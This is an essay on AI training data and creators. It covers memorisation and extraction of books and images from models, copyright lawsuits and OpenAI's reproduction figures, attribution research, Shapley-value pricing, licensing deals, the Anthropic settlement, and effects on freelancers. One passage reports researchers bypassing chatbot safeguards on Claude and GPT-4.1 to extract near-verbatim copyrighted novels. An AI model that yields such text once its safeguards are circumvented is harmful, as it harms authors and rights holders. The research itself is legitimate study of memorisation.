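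About one in 3,000 of the likeliest candidates is a low rate, and it would surely be lower for pictures that appeared online only once, but it varies between models. Imagen, a larger model that Google trained for longer on fewer pictures, had memorised 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated pictures that the researchers tried, and three of 500 unusual ones that occurred only once. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, then found copies in Stable Diffusion 2.0 and Midjourney v4, and showed that removing duplicates from the training data doesn't entirely prevent them. Some were what he calls "template verbatims", in which the model reproduces most of a picture intact but varies parts of it.

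### Whole books

Cooper and colleagues tested 14 models with downloadable weights on 200 books from Books3, the pirated collection that Meta used for Llama. They drew half the books at random and chose the rest, which included bestsellers, obscure titles and works by authors suing Meta.

Most of the models had memorised almost nothing of most of the books. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3. But it had memorised George Orwell's *1984* and about 96% of the first *Harry Potter* novel. Given only the opening words, it generated nearly all of the *Harry Potter* novel, with mostly small differences in formatting.

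The table compares that book with *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff in the authors' case against Meta. The developers of all three models had used Books3. Each figure is the share of the book in passages that a model would reproduce word for word at least once in 100 attempts, or at least once in two.

| Model | *Harry Potter*, 1 in 100 | *Harry Potter*, 1 in 2 | *Sandman Slim*, 1 in 100 | *Sandman Slim*, 1 in 2 |
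|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% | 0.26% |

Fame explains part of the difference between the books, since people quote and repost *Harry Potter* all over the web. The passages of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* that the seven largest models had all memorised are also well-known quotations. The developer's choices matter too. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 49% of *The Alchemist*, while two Chinese models of similar size had memorised 4% and 6%. Companies therefore have some control over how much a model keeps, which weakens the excuse that memorisation is an unavoidable accident.

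These results are minimum figures, because a longer prompt can extract more of the text. Llama 3.1 70B reproduced about 12.5% of *Beloved* when prompted with 50 tokens and nearly 80% when prompted with 800.

Commercial chatbots have safeguards against reproducing their training text, and the public can't inspect their weights. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four of them in August and September 2025, counting only long stretches of near-verbatim text. Their best runs recovered 95.8% of the first *Harry Potter* novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They had to bypass safeguards on Claude and GPT-4.1, but not on Gemini or Grok.

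Those numbers don't rank the models, because the settings differed and GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. Its weights may contain much more of the book than it output. *Harry Potter* also isn't typical. Most of the experiments on eleven books still in copyright recovered 10% or less, although Claude reproduced nearly all of two of those books. Newer models may behave differently, but the results are hard to reconcile with the statement that a model stores no excerpt, unless "store" means keeping a separate file.

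### Why OpenAI's figure is so much lower

OpenAI reports a very different figure in the lawsuit brought by The New York Times and other news publishers. Its expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations for the publishers' articles and found 24 verbatim reproductions, or 0.00012%. The company gave this figure in its September brief, *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), and repeated it in October, as PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports. The publishers' experts found similar or lower rates, and the two longest passages OpenAI mentions were 29 and 43 words long. For the authors' books, OpenAI puts the rate at no more than 0.00007% of conversations.

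This finding is compatible with the results on books because the two studies measured different things. Cooper and colleagues measured how much of a given book someone could extract from a model, while OpenAI's expert measured how often ChatGPT users get a copy of one of these publishers' articles. Most of the 20 million conversations presumably have nothing to do with old news, and a request for a recipe, for example, adds to the denominator without testing the model's memory. OpenAI also trains its models to refuse requests for such copies, so the rate partly reflects how well the refusals work, and a company could reduce it to zero without removing any memorized text from the weights.

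The sample is in dispute. In a July 2026 motion, the News Plaintiffs (2026) accuse OpenAI of deleting or compressing billions of conversations so that nobody could search them, and say they had to accept the sample of 20 million instead. Earlier, OpenAI (2025) told the court that the publishers conceded that 0.001% to 0.006% of the sample might support their claim. That would be 200 to 1,200 conversations, though "might support" is a much looser standard than verbatim copying.

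Both sides also ran deliberate tests, which are closer to the experiments on books. OpenAI's expert gave ChatGPT more than 9,400 prompts about 19 articles and recovered an average of 2.3% of their text. The publishers' experts used more than 250 million prompts and recovered parts of fewer than 2.6% of the works they tested for, with under 4.4% of each on average. The New York Times alone is suing over 6,030,928 articles, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. At a rate of 2.6%, that would come to about 157,000 articles.

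The right measurement depends on the complaint. Sag (2026) argues in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* that courts should judge training by what models produce under realistic conditions. The figure of 24 in 20 million is good evidence that ChatGPT rarely replaces a newspaper's archive by reciting its articles. But the charge of extractivism is also about what a company holds and profits from, and the contents of the weights show that better. On this evidence, the weights hold a few famous books more or less whole, scattered passages from many others, and no recoverable text from most.

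### What a model learns from an artist's name

None of these measurements captures an artist's style. Nasr and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Barack Obama and got a recognisable one that matched no training picture, so they didn't count it as memorised. By the same rule, a new painting in the style of the fantasy illustrator Greg Rutkowski would not count as evidence that the model had kept anything from his work.

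During training, a name in a caption works like any other word. If thousands of pictures have "Thomas Kinkade" in their captions, a model can reduce its error by connecting those words with glowing windows, pastel skies and stone bridges. The connection comes from what the pictures share, so the model doesn't have to store any of them. After training, a user can type the name to get those features in a picture of something Kinkade never painted.

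A model can learn an artist's name from more than one dataset. Rutkowski's name appeared in only 15 captions in the searchable part of Stable Diffusion's data, yet users found that it worked in prompts. One possible reason is that the first version of Stable Diffusion used OpenAI's CLIP to process prompts. CLIP had been trained on a separate set of captions and may already have linked his name with a kind of picture.

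The illustrator with the heron isn't named in her picture's caption, so the model has no word to connect with her way of painting. Her picture, like thousands by other people, slightly changes what the model produces for "watercolour" and "heron". Users can't request her style by name, and they won't come across her name either. Famous artists' grievances are more visible, but people like her make up most of the collective labour that critics of extraction have in mind.

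OpenAI says that nobody owns style, just as nobody owns facts or grammar. This is broadly right as a statement about copyright, and artists have good reason to want it to stay that way, because almost all of them began by imitating someone. But a style can be very valuable even if nobody owns it. The Authors Guild quotes OpenAI's head of model writing quality, Tarun Gogineni, as saying that his "research mission" was to have GPT models write the last two books of George R. R. Martin's unfinished series. That would take Martin's characters and plot as well as his style. Gogineni also said that models could do nothing great without "the vast lineage of human mastery recorded in bytes".

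### Tracing an output to its sources

If somebody generates a watercolour of a heron, it would be useful to know whose pictures it came from, partly because some proposals would pay artists by their measured contribution. The direct test is to retrain the model without one artist's work and see whether the same prompt and random starting noise produce a different picture. With a commercial model, this would be extremely expensive for each artist tested.

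*Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable* (Dai and Gifford, 2026) tests the effect of removing a training picture without retraining the generator. Dai and Gifford built each generator from several separately trained models, averaged the models' predictions, and used each picture to train only some of them. Switching off every model trained on a given picture left a generator that had never used that picture but had still used all the others. They did this with 24 generators, trained on between 256 and 162,770 pictures, and looked for the largest change to each output that removing any single picture could cause.

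The more pictures a generator had trained on, the less its output changed when one artist's works were removed from the training set. A generator trained on 1,336 artworks produced an image whose closest match was a fifteenth-century painting attributed to Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden. Without Campin's works, the image came out very different. A generator trained on 50,000 artworks produced an image that most resembled a landscape by Thomas Jones, but removing everything by Jones barely altered it. As the training sets grew, it became more common for the closest match to be by an artist whose work had barely affected the image.

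Applying this finding to commercial models, which can train on a billion pictures or more, is an extrapolation, though the trend supports it. Dai and Gifford accept that such models still occasionally produce a near-copy, which can be traced. Their text-prompted generators were trained on celebrity faces, so the experiments didn't test prompts that name an artist, the use artists complain about most.

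Removing an artist's files also doesn't remove the artist's influence. Kaptur's *Can AI images be traced back to their sources* observes that a famous work survives in the reproductions, crops and descriptions that remain. Asked about David Hockney's *A Bigger Splash*, Dai told Yavuz (2026), in *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, that a model might produce something like it from parodies and other echoes. The test would then show that Hockney's own files made no difference, although the idea for the picture was his.

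Serrà, Goswami and colleagues at Sony say in *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew* (2026) that existing methods for tracing an image to its training data are too unreliable for real use. Many also need full access to the model, which outsiders don't have, as *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025) notes. Tracing an image to a whole group of pictures, such as an artistic style, looks more promising. *GUDA* estimates how an output would change if such a group were missing from the training data, and Dai and Gifford don't rule out this kind of tracing.

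A company could argue from their result that it owes the illustrator nothing, since its model would produce the same herons without her. But it could say this to every artist, and as Dai told Yavuz, there would be no model if all of them withdrew their work. "The more infringement you do, the less infringing the output is", he said, if the training counts as infringement. So the finding counts against claims that a particular image was made from a particular artist's work, but it fits the critics' claim that the resource is collective.

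### Whether machines learn as people do

OpenAI has a serious argument for comparing a model to a student. People learn to write by reading, and nobody thinks a novelist owes a fee to every author who shaped her prose. If a model also learns general patterns and then produces new sentences, it seems arbitrary to forbid the company from doing what the novelist does freely. Federal judge William Alsup compared training to teaching schoolchildren to write. Two days later, another federal judge, Vince Chhabria, called the comparison inapt.

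Reisner rejects the comparison with human learning because, as he describes it, AI copies its training data and uses those copies in its outputs. This is a fair description of what Llama 3.1 70B does with *1984* and *Harry Potter*, but it fails as a general account because most books leave no recoverable text and the model doesn't have room to store them. Memorising also doesn't separate machines from people, since plenty of people can recite a poem. But a person who publishes a memorised poem as her own has still copied it, so the comparison gives a company no defence for the passages its model reproduces.

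The differences in scale and ownership are harder to answer. Somebody who reads 300 words a minute for two hours a day would read about 790 million words in 60 years. Fifteen trillion tokens are roughly 11 trillion words, or about 14,000 such lifetimes of reading. A student can learn to write well from a few hundred books, which she or a library has usually paid for, while a developer needs a large part of everything people have written and has to copy it all to use it. A defender can reply that reading more isn't wrong, and that the more a model trains on, the less it depends on any one author.

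The student also can sell only her work, not her ability, and she can write only one book at a time. A company can run as many copies of a model as its computers can handle, and can sell the model outright. Publishing the weights addresses much of the objection about ownership but not the one about scale, and it gives everyone who downloads them whatever books the weights contain.

Even if models learned exactly as people do, that wouldn't settle whether training is fair. People may learn freely from books because a rule against it would be intolerable and would leave nobody able to write new ones. Those reasons concern what learning means for people, so a company that wants the same freedom for its models has to give other reasons, such as how the models benefit the public.

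## What the works are worth, and who is paid

Critics of AI companies say that the people whose work trained the models should get a share of the gains. One could calculate that share from what it would cost to produce the works again, how much they improve a model, or what buyers pay for such material. Estimates for a single novel can range from a few dollars to several thousand, depending on the method.

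### The cost of writing it again

Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimate what a developer would have to pay people to write a training dataset from scratch. They keep the estimate low on purpose. Their imaginary writers type 30 words a minute without stopping to think, and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. At that speed their own paper would have taken about two hours, and a footnote admits that it "took considerably longer". The sum is

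cost = number of words / (30 × 60) × $3.85

which comes to about $2.14 per thousand words, or $2.14 billion per trillion.

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, is one of the 64 models Kandpal and Raffel studied. Its developers trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 11.1 trillion words if a token averages three-quarters of a word. Typing that much would take 6.2 billion hours, roughly a year's full-time work for three million people, and would cost $23.7 billion. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million, so the text would cost more than 4,000 times as much. Kandpal and Raffel's figure is 6,000 times, and counting each token as a whole word would explain most of the difference. DeepSeek-V3 was unusually cheap to train. For most of the other models, the text would cost between 10 and 1,000 times as much as the training.

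The estimate is far too low for good writing. It values a 70,000-word novel at $150 and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at $85,560, although the encyclopedia's fifteenth edition cost $32 million before printing. The estimate may be too high for the dataset as a whole, because it applies the same rate per word to a shop listing as to a novel and assumes that a developer would still want all the text if it had to pay. Kandpal and Raffel cite evidence that a model can train on the same text four times with little loss of quality. If DeepSeek had bought a quarter of the words and trained on them four times, the bill would have fallen to about $5.9 billion, which is still more than a thousand times the cost of the training run.

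A bigger difficulty is that the cost of making a work doesn't determine what its users owe. In an example from Kandpal and Raffel, an engineer who gets promoted for something she learned from a blog post doesn't owe the blogger the cost of writing it. Some writers have also been paid already, such as the regional newspaper reporter who wrote the flood story. So the $23.7 billion isn't a debt, but it does show that training data is expensive to produce. Developers got it cheaply mainly because they didn't pay the people who wrote it.

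### What each source adds to the model

Another way to price a work is by how much it improves the model. The obvious test is to remove the work and measure how much worse the model gets. Meta relied on such a test when authors sued it. Its expert found that a single book changed its model's performance by less than 0.06%, which Meta called no different from noise. If the same is true of every book, no author seems to have much of a claim.

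This test can give no credit to archives that overlap. Suppose that archives A and B contain much the same news-agency reports, so that adding either one or both raises a model's score by 6 points. Archive C covers something else and always adds 3, so training on all three raises the score by 9. Removing either A or B alone leaves the score unchanged, but removing both cuts the gain to 3. If the company paid each archive for the points the model would lose without it, C would be paid for 3 points and A and B would get nothing, although together they account for two-thirds of the gain.

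The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, avoids this. It is the average amount a source adds when the sources join one at a time, taken over every possible order.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| A, C, B | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| C, A, B | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 6 | 3 |
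| **Average** | **3** | **3** | **3** |

As a formula, the value of source *i* among *n* sources is

*φ*(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! · (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] · [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

where the sum runs over every group *S* that leaves out *i*, |*S*| is the number of sources in the group, and *v*(*S*) is the score of a model trained on it. For A, the groups are nobody, B alone, C alone, and B with C, which gives ⅓ · 6 + ⅙ · 0 + ⅙ · 6 + ⅓ · 0 = 3.

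The shares add up to the full 9 points, interchangeable sources get equal amounts, and a source that never adds anything gets nothing. Shapley's rule is the only one that has these properties and also lets us add up a source's shares from separate uses.

Meta's argument is therefore partly right. If there were a thousand interchangeable archives instead of two, each would get 0.006 points, so the share of any single work is tiny. But the shares would still add up to 6 points, and removing one archive at a time would not reveal that total. Dai and Gifford's experiment has the same limit because it removed one artist at a time.

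In *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024), Wang, Deng and colleagues propose paying royalties this way. They score a model by the probability that it would produce a given picture or text, and retrain it on different combinations of sources to see how that probability changes. In one experiment, the sources were paintings by Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt. A painter got the largest share when the picture was in his style, but the four shares were nearly equal when the prompt had nothing to do with any of them. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the method is fair, but it also means the method divides the whole royalty among four painters who contributed next to nothing to the picture.

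Four sources have 16 possible combinations and 20 have more than a million, and in principle each combination would need its own model. Quicker approximations exist, but Kandpal and Raffel say that many remain impractical for large language models. Wang and colleagues expect their scheme to work best with a handful of owners, and warn that a very small source's share would be minimal and possibly noisy. The scheme could suit a stock agency with millions of pictures, but the share of an illustrator with one picture might depend mostly on chance.

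The method also leaves some choices to whoever runs it. If B's owner listed the archive twice under different names, there would be three interchangeable sources worth 2 points each, and the owner would collect 4 points instead of 3. The example leaves out the company that trains the model. If the company joins as a fourth player, and the archives are worth nothing without it, A and B get 1 point each, C gets 1.5 and the company gets 5.5. Wang and colleagues accept that developers should keep part of the revenue, but the mathematics doesn't determine whether the company should count as one player or as several, with its engineers and chip suppliers counted separately.

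### What buyers have paid

Buyers and sellers don't set prices by the Shapley value. If two owners hold similar works and one asks for payment, the company can go to the other. Competition between them may push the price towards zero, even though the company badly needs one of the works. Owners therefore do best when their works have no close substitute, or when they hold so many that a buyer would rather sign one contract with them than thousands with smaller owners.

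News publishers have made some of the largest deals. In 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that its owner, News Corp, would get more than $250 million over five years from OpenAI, partly as credits for using OpenAI's products. It later reported that Amazon was paying The New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year, close to 1% of the newspaper's annual revenue. Such deals often let a chatbot summarise or display current articles, so part of the money is for fresh news, and outsiders don't know how much is for training. Staff journalists generally have no right to a share because their employer owns the copyright. Le Monde, unusually, has agreed to give its newsroom a quarter of such income.

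Book licences give a clearer price for one work. In late 2024 HarperCollins asked some authors to let an AI company, reportedly Microsoft, train on their books for three years. The offer was $5,000 per title, half of it for the author, and authors could refuse. Academic publishers have been less careful about asking their authors. When Taylor & Francis sold Microsoft access to its books and journals for an initial fee of over $10 million, scholars complained that they had learned of the deal from the press.

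Pictures are much cheaper. Reuters reported in 2024 that Freepik, a stock-image company, had licensed most of its 200 million images at 2 to 4 cents each. At that rate the heron picture would earn at most 4 cents, before the agency took its cut. All 5.85 billion pictures in LAION-5B would cost between $117 million and $234 million. A large technology company could easily afford that, but each maker would still receive almost nothing. Shutterstock, a bigger agency, earned $104 million from AI licences in 2023, according to Bloomberg, and passes part of this to photographers through a fund.

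In music, Universal settled with the song generator Udio in October 2025, and Warner made deals with Udio and its rival Suno the following month. The labels said artists could choose whether to take part, but did not publish a price. What a musician receives depends on her contract with the label.

Online platforms keep the most money from licensing. Reddit told investors in 2024 that it had signed data licences worth $203 million over two to three years. Its terms let it license users' posts, but the users are paid nothing.

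All these prices come from a market in which buyers had often taken similar material for free and weren't sure they needed permission. Buyers of a licence get convenient access and protection from lawsuits as well as the works, so prices would probably rise if courts required permission and fall if they ruled it unnecessary. Most of the material has no market price. Kandpal and Raffel point out that the great majority of training text comes from people who have received nothing, and that few web pages record the author in a form that software could read. A company that wanted to pay these people would often not know who they are.

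### The Anthropic settlement

The largest payment so far came from a lawsuit settlement. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors and publishers whose books it had downloaded from pirate sites, after a judge ruled that keeping the pirated copies in a library was not fair use. A second judge gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) records claims for 440,490 of the 482,460 eligible works, or 91.3%. In most class actions, around a tenth of those eligible file claims.

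The lawyers had asked for $187.5 million. The judge thought this would be a windfall and cut it to just under 7% of the fund. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reproduces a calculation by the novelist Courtney Milan of what that leaves for each book:

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Settlement fund | $1,500,000,000 |
| Lawyers' fees | $101,561,111 |
| Lawyers' expenses | $2,635,197 |
| Reserve for administration | $18,220,000 |
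| Awards to the three lead plaintiffs | $45,000 |
| Left for rights holders | $1,377,538,692 |
| Per claimed work | $3,127.28 |
| Author's half, under the usual split | $1,563.64 |

Every work gets the same amount, however well it sold. For trade and university-press books, the author and publisher each get half unless one of them asks for a different split. Bloomberg Law's *Authors Detail Plan to Split Share of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Deal* (2025) reports that the lawyers made this the default because they couldn't review every contract. Authors who own all the rights, such as those who self-published, keep the whole sum. Textbooks have no default, so the split depends on the contract. According to PayAuthors (2026), the Textbook and Academic Authors Association complained to the judge in October that the procedure for resolving disagreements was confusing and favoured publishers.

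If authors and publishers split the payment for every book equally, authors would get about $689 million, or 46% of what Anthropic is paying. Their actual share could be higher, because some authors own all their rights, or lower if textbook publishers take more than half. Payments to individual authors are small, but a publisher collects on its entire list. Bloomsbury has 14,087 titles in the settlement, and Writer Beware estimates its half at about $21 million. Many authors objected that their publishers hadn't written a word. Publishers can answer that the law treats them as owners too, and that an even split is more generous to authors than an ordinary royalty on sales.

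The first payments were due in the week of 23 November 2026. The Authors Guild's guide for claimants, *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*, gives the first instalment as $2,203.56 per work, about 70% of the total, for books whose owners agree on the split. Faisal (2026) reported in *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* that the money had started to arrive. Anthropic had until September 2027 to pay the remaining $450 million, but its stock-market flotation in November brought the deadline forward to 30 days after the listing. Disputed claims will take longer, and a court-appointed special master will decide those that the parties can't settle. Law firms that got no share of the fees and an author who objected to the terms appealed in August, but the appeals did not stop the first payments.

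Anthropic is paying $3,127 per book for having pirated the books, not for training on them. The amount reflects what it might have lost at trial, where damages could have ranged from $200 to $150,000 per work. The authors gave up their claims over past copying but not over what Anthropic's models produce, and the company did not get permission for future use. The earlier ruling allows it to buy a used copy and scan it instead, which costs around ten dollars, judging by its bulk purchases, and none of that goes to the author.

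The settlement also excludes most of the roughly seven million pirated files, partly because some were duplicates and partly because of its registration rule. A book qualified only if it was registered with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication, and either before the download or within three months of publication. Many foreign authors had never registered their books. Other authors had relied on publishers who failed to register them, and the Authors Guild says Macmillan has offered to compensate its own authors for the money they lost this way. In *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* (Veltman, 2026), some authors who qualified said the sum was small compared with the continuing threat from AI. Still, rights holders withdrew only 1,802 works by the deadline, so nearly everyone who could take the money preferred it to the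 risk of a trial.

### Data as labour

All of these payments treat a work as property. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier and the economist Glen Weyl would rather treat data as labour and pay people for it. In *Who Owns the Future?* (2013), Lanier imagines a network that records who contributed what and sends them a small payment each time somebody makes money from their contribution. Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues, including Lanier and Weyl, developed the idea in *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018). They argue that technology companies treat data as capital, a by-product of people's online lives that belongs to whoever collects it, and offer free services in return. If companies paid for data, people would have a reason to supply better data, and those whose jobs AI took over would have another source of income and self-respect.

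They recognise that a few very large companies buy most of the data and can hold the price down. One of their proposals is a union of data workers that would bargain and, if necessary, strike. The example of the three archives shows why this could work. A and B can each be replaced by the other, so on their own they have to accept whatever the company offers. If they negotiate together, the company stands to lose 6 points, so they can ask for a price close to what those points are worth.

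In *Radical Markets* (2018), Weyl and the lawyer Eric Posner suggested that data might one day bring an American family of four more than $20,000 a year. Their forecast assumes an economy in which AI does far more of the work than it does now. On present figures, the sums are much smaller. Even if DeepSeek had paid the full $23.7 billion and all of it had gone to Americans, each would have received a single payment of about $70.

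The proposal suits people who make data to order, such as paid labellers, or who keep supplying it. It suits the illustrator less well, because payment can't improve a painting of a heron she finished years ago, though it might help her afford to paint the next one. To call her painting data labour is also to accept the company's view of it as raw material and to ask only for a better price, whereas the reciprocity Leanne Simpson described includes consent and a continuing relationship. Kandpal and Raffel warn that if the law required payment up front, only the richest companies might be able to train large models. They suggest royalties, which would rise with a model's revenue and cost a small developer little at the start.

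### Where the surplus goes

Anyone who wants to redistribute the gains from training has to account for the large part that never reaches the companies that train the models. The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson asked Americans how much they would need to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. From the answers, they estimated that it was worth $97 billion to US users in 2024, while the leading developers earned about $7 billion from it in the US. The estimate is probably too high, because people tend to ask for more to give something up than they would pay to get it, but even a quarter of it would be more than three times what the developers earned.

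Nvidia, which designs most of the processors used for AI, made a profit of $72.9 billion in the year to January 2025, nearly 50 times the Anthropic settlement. OpenAI, which uses Nvidia's chips, reportedly lost about $5 billion in 2024, so a royalty on AI developers' profits would have raised nothing from it that year. A royalty on revenue would have raised some money, though developers might have passed the cost on to customers.

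Investors were willing to fund these losses because they expected large profits later. Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026) puts the company's flotation at $81.3 billion, and the whole settlement is less than 2% of that. Buyers paid this money for shares, so it isn't profit from books, and they may lose it. But unlike an author who accepted $1,563.64 for her novel, they own part of whatever the models earn from now on.

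## What happens to creators and to shared archives

The illustrator can lose commissions to AI. She can also lose sales because thousands of generated herons appear in the same catalogue and buyers no longer find hers. A third harm is to shared archives such as Wikipedia and Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. For each harm, it matters whether licensing the training data would have prevented it.

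### Commissioned work

Freelance platforms have the best data on commissions because they record every job post and payment. Most researchers take the jobs that AI can do, see how they changed after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and subtract the change in other jobs over the same months:

effect = (change in exposed jobs) − (change in other jobs)

This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that changed both groups equally, such as a general slump in hiring. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), a study of Bangladeshi freelancers, cites the best-known result, by Demirci and colleagues. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding jobs prone to automation had fallen by 21% relative to posts for more manual work. Posts for image creation fell by 17% after image generators arrived.

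Losses for individual freelancers look smaller. Hui, Reshef and Zhou tracked freelancers' employment records on Upwork and found that those in exposed occupations got about 2% fewer jobs a month and earned about 5% less. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), which reviews this research, notes that high-quality freelancers also lost out. It also describes work by Teutloff and colleagues, who found the steepest falls in short writing and translation jobs. In fields such as machine-learning programming, demand rose for skilled freelancers and fell for beginners.

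Early findings conflict on how AI affects image work. According to *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026), one study of Upwork found fewer jobs and lower pay in design, image editing and art, while another study found no effect on image work, presumably because image generators were still too limited at the time.

The most recent figures come from OpenAI and Upwork, which both have a stake in the results. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) reports that job posts for content writing fell more than twice as fast as posts overall between early 2023 and early 2025. Over the following year, content writing shrank from 1.84% to 1.27% of all posts, and art and illustration from 1.24% to 1.10%, while video and animation grew from 8.6% to 10%. Of 63 kinds of work, 43 fit the simple explanation that clients stop hiring for work people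 often do with ChatGPT. The comparison is descriptive, so other changes in what clients want may explain part of the pattern.

Some artists gained. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (2023) studies how the sudden leak of an advanced image generator affected a Chinese platform for art commissions. Orders and total revenue rose while the average price fell, and established artists kept most of the market. But the growth came mainly from cheap personal orders, which would do little for illustrators who want work from art directors.

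Surveys are weaker evidence because they ask creators to judge why their income changed. In a poll covered by The Decoder's *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI*, about 12% of Japanese creative professionals said that AI had reduced their income over the past year, and 2.7% said they had lost more than half. Asia Business Daily's *AI Impact* reports that 22% of Japanese creators said their income had declined and that 49% expect further falls within three years. Forecasts depend even more on assumptions. In 2024, CISAC, the international body for societies that collect royalties, predicted that music creators would have 24% of their revenue at risk by 2028, a figure that reflects its members' fears rather than observed losses.

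Clients who have stopped hiring creators have done so because the tools are cheap and good enough. Adobe says it trained its Firefly generator on licensed and out-of-copyright pictures, but an art director can replace an illustrator with Firefly as easily as with any other generator.

### Trained writers against fine-tuned models

When somebody trains a model on a particular author's books, the link between those books and the competition she faces is much closer. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) tested how well such models write.

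The researchers recruited 28 writers from leading American master's programmes in creative writing and paid them $75 per passage. Each passage could be up to 450 words long and had to imitate one of 50 acclaimed authors, among them Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. The instructions contained 20 extracts from the author's books, a description of the style, and a detailed outline of a real passage by that author. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions. The writers produced three passages for each author, and each was paired with a passage from a model, making 150 pairs.

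For the second round, the researchers bought the complete works of 30 living authors as ebooks and cut them into extracts of 250 to 650 words. GPT-4o described what happened in each extract. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate GPT-4o model for each author to turn the descriptions back into the author's prose. They kept the test passages out of the training data. Each model wrote one passage, which they paired with each of the three human versions, making 90 pairs.

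The 28 writers, along with 516 college-educated readers recruited online, judged the pairs without knowing which passage came from a model. The writers never judged their own work. Participants chose the better-written passage in some comparisons, while in others they also saw the author's original and chose the passage closer to its style.

The results are odds ratios, which look more dramatic than they are. If *p* is the share of comparisons that the AI passage wins, the ratio divides the AI's odds of winning by the human's:

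odds ratio = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] ÷ [(1 − *p*) / *p*] = [*p* / (1 − *p*)]²

An odds ratio of 8.16 therefore means that AI won about 74% of the time, not eight times out of nine. The table converts the other ratios the same way.

| Readers | Question | Odds ratio, prompted models | AI wins | Odds ratio, fine-tuned models | AI wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Closer to the author's style | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
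| Trained writers | Better written | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| General readers | Closer to the author's style | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |
| General readers | Better written | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |

Fine-tuning reversed the experts' verdict, apparently because it removed clichés and other signs of AI writing. Pangram, an AI-text detector, flagged 97% of the prompted passages and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Authors with many books were no easier to imitate than authors with few. Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81 per author, while the human writers would have charged $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. The $81 excludes the considerable work of turning raw text into a publishable novel.

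The experiment doesn't show that readers would rather have a model's novel than Rushdie's. The human writers were imitating somebody else, and a 450-word passage doesn't have to sustain a plot. General readers agreed with one another only slightly more than they would have by chance. None of the readers knew which passages came from AI, and they might have chosen differently if they had. But the models date from 2024, and current ones are much stronger.

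A licence would matter more here than in most cases, because the improvement came from fine-tuning on the author's own books. A rule requiring her consent would let her refuse or charge a fee. It would not stop anyone from pasting 20 extracts into a general chatbot, and general readers already thought the passages produced that way were slightly better written than the human ones.

### Crowded marketplaces

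*Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) examines what happened when one of the largest stock-image agencies sold AI-generated images alongside human work. The agency announced in December 2022 that artists could sell AI images if they labelled them, and put the policy into effect about six months later. For legal reasons, it kept AI images out of searches for brand names, which gave the researchers a control group. All images are priced the same, so AI images can't undercut human work on price.

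An abstract for a talk by Goldberg, in the Ryan Institute's *AI & Innovation Speaker Series* (2026), gives updated estimates:

| | All images | Images made without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Images produced | +136% | −15% |
| Active artists | +47% | −29% |
| Sales | +82% | −28% |

Buyers had more pictures to choose from and, by the researchers' measure, better ones. Sales of pictures made without AI fell by almost the same proportion as the number of artists making them, so the artists who stayed probably sold about as much as before on average. The losses fell on those who left. The 2025 draft reports that the number of artists working without AI fell by about 20% in searches that mostly return pictures of people and by about 24% in others. Goldberg and Lam suggest that photographers have some protection because the agency requires a signed release from anyone recognisable. Pictures of herons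 need no such release, so the illustrator would be in the harder-hit group.

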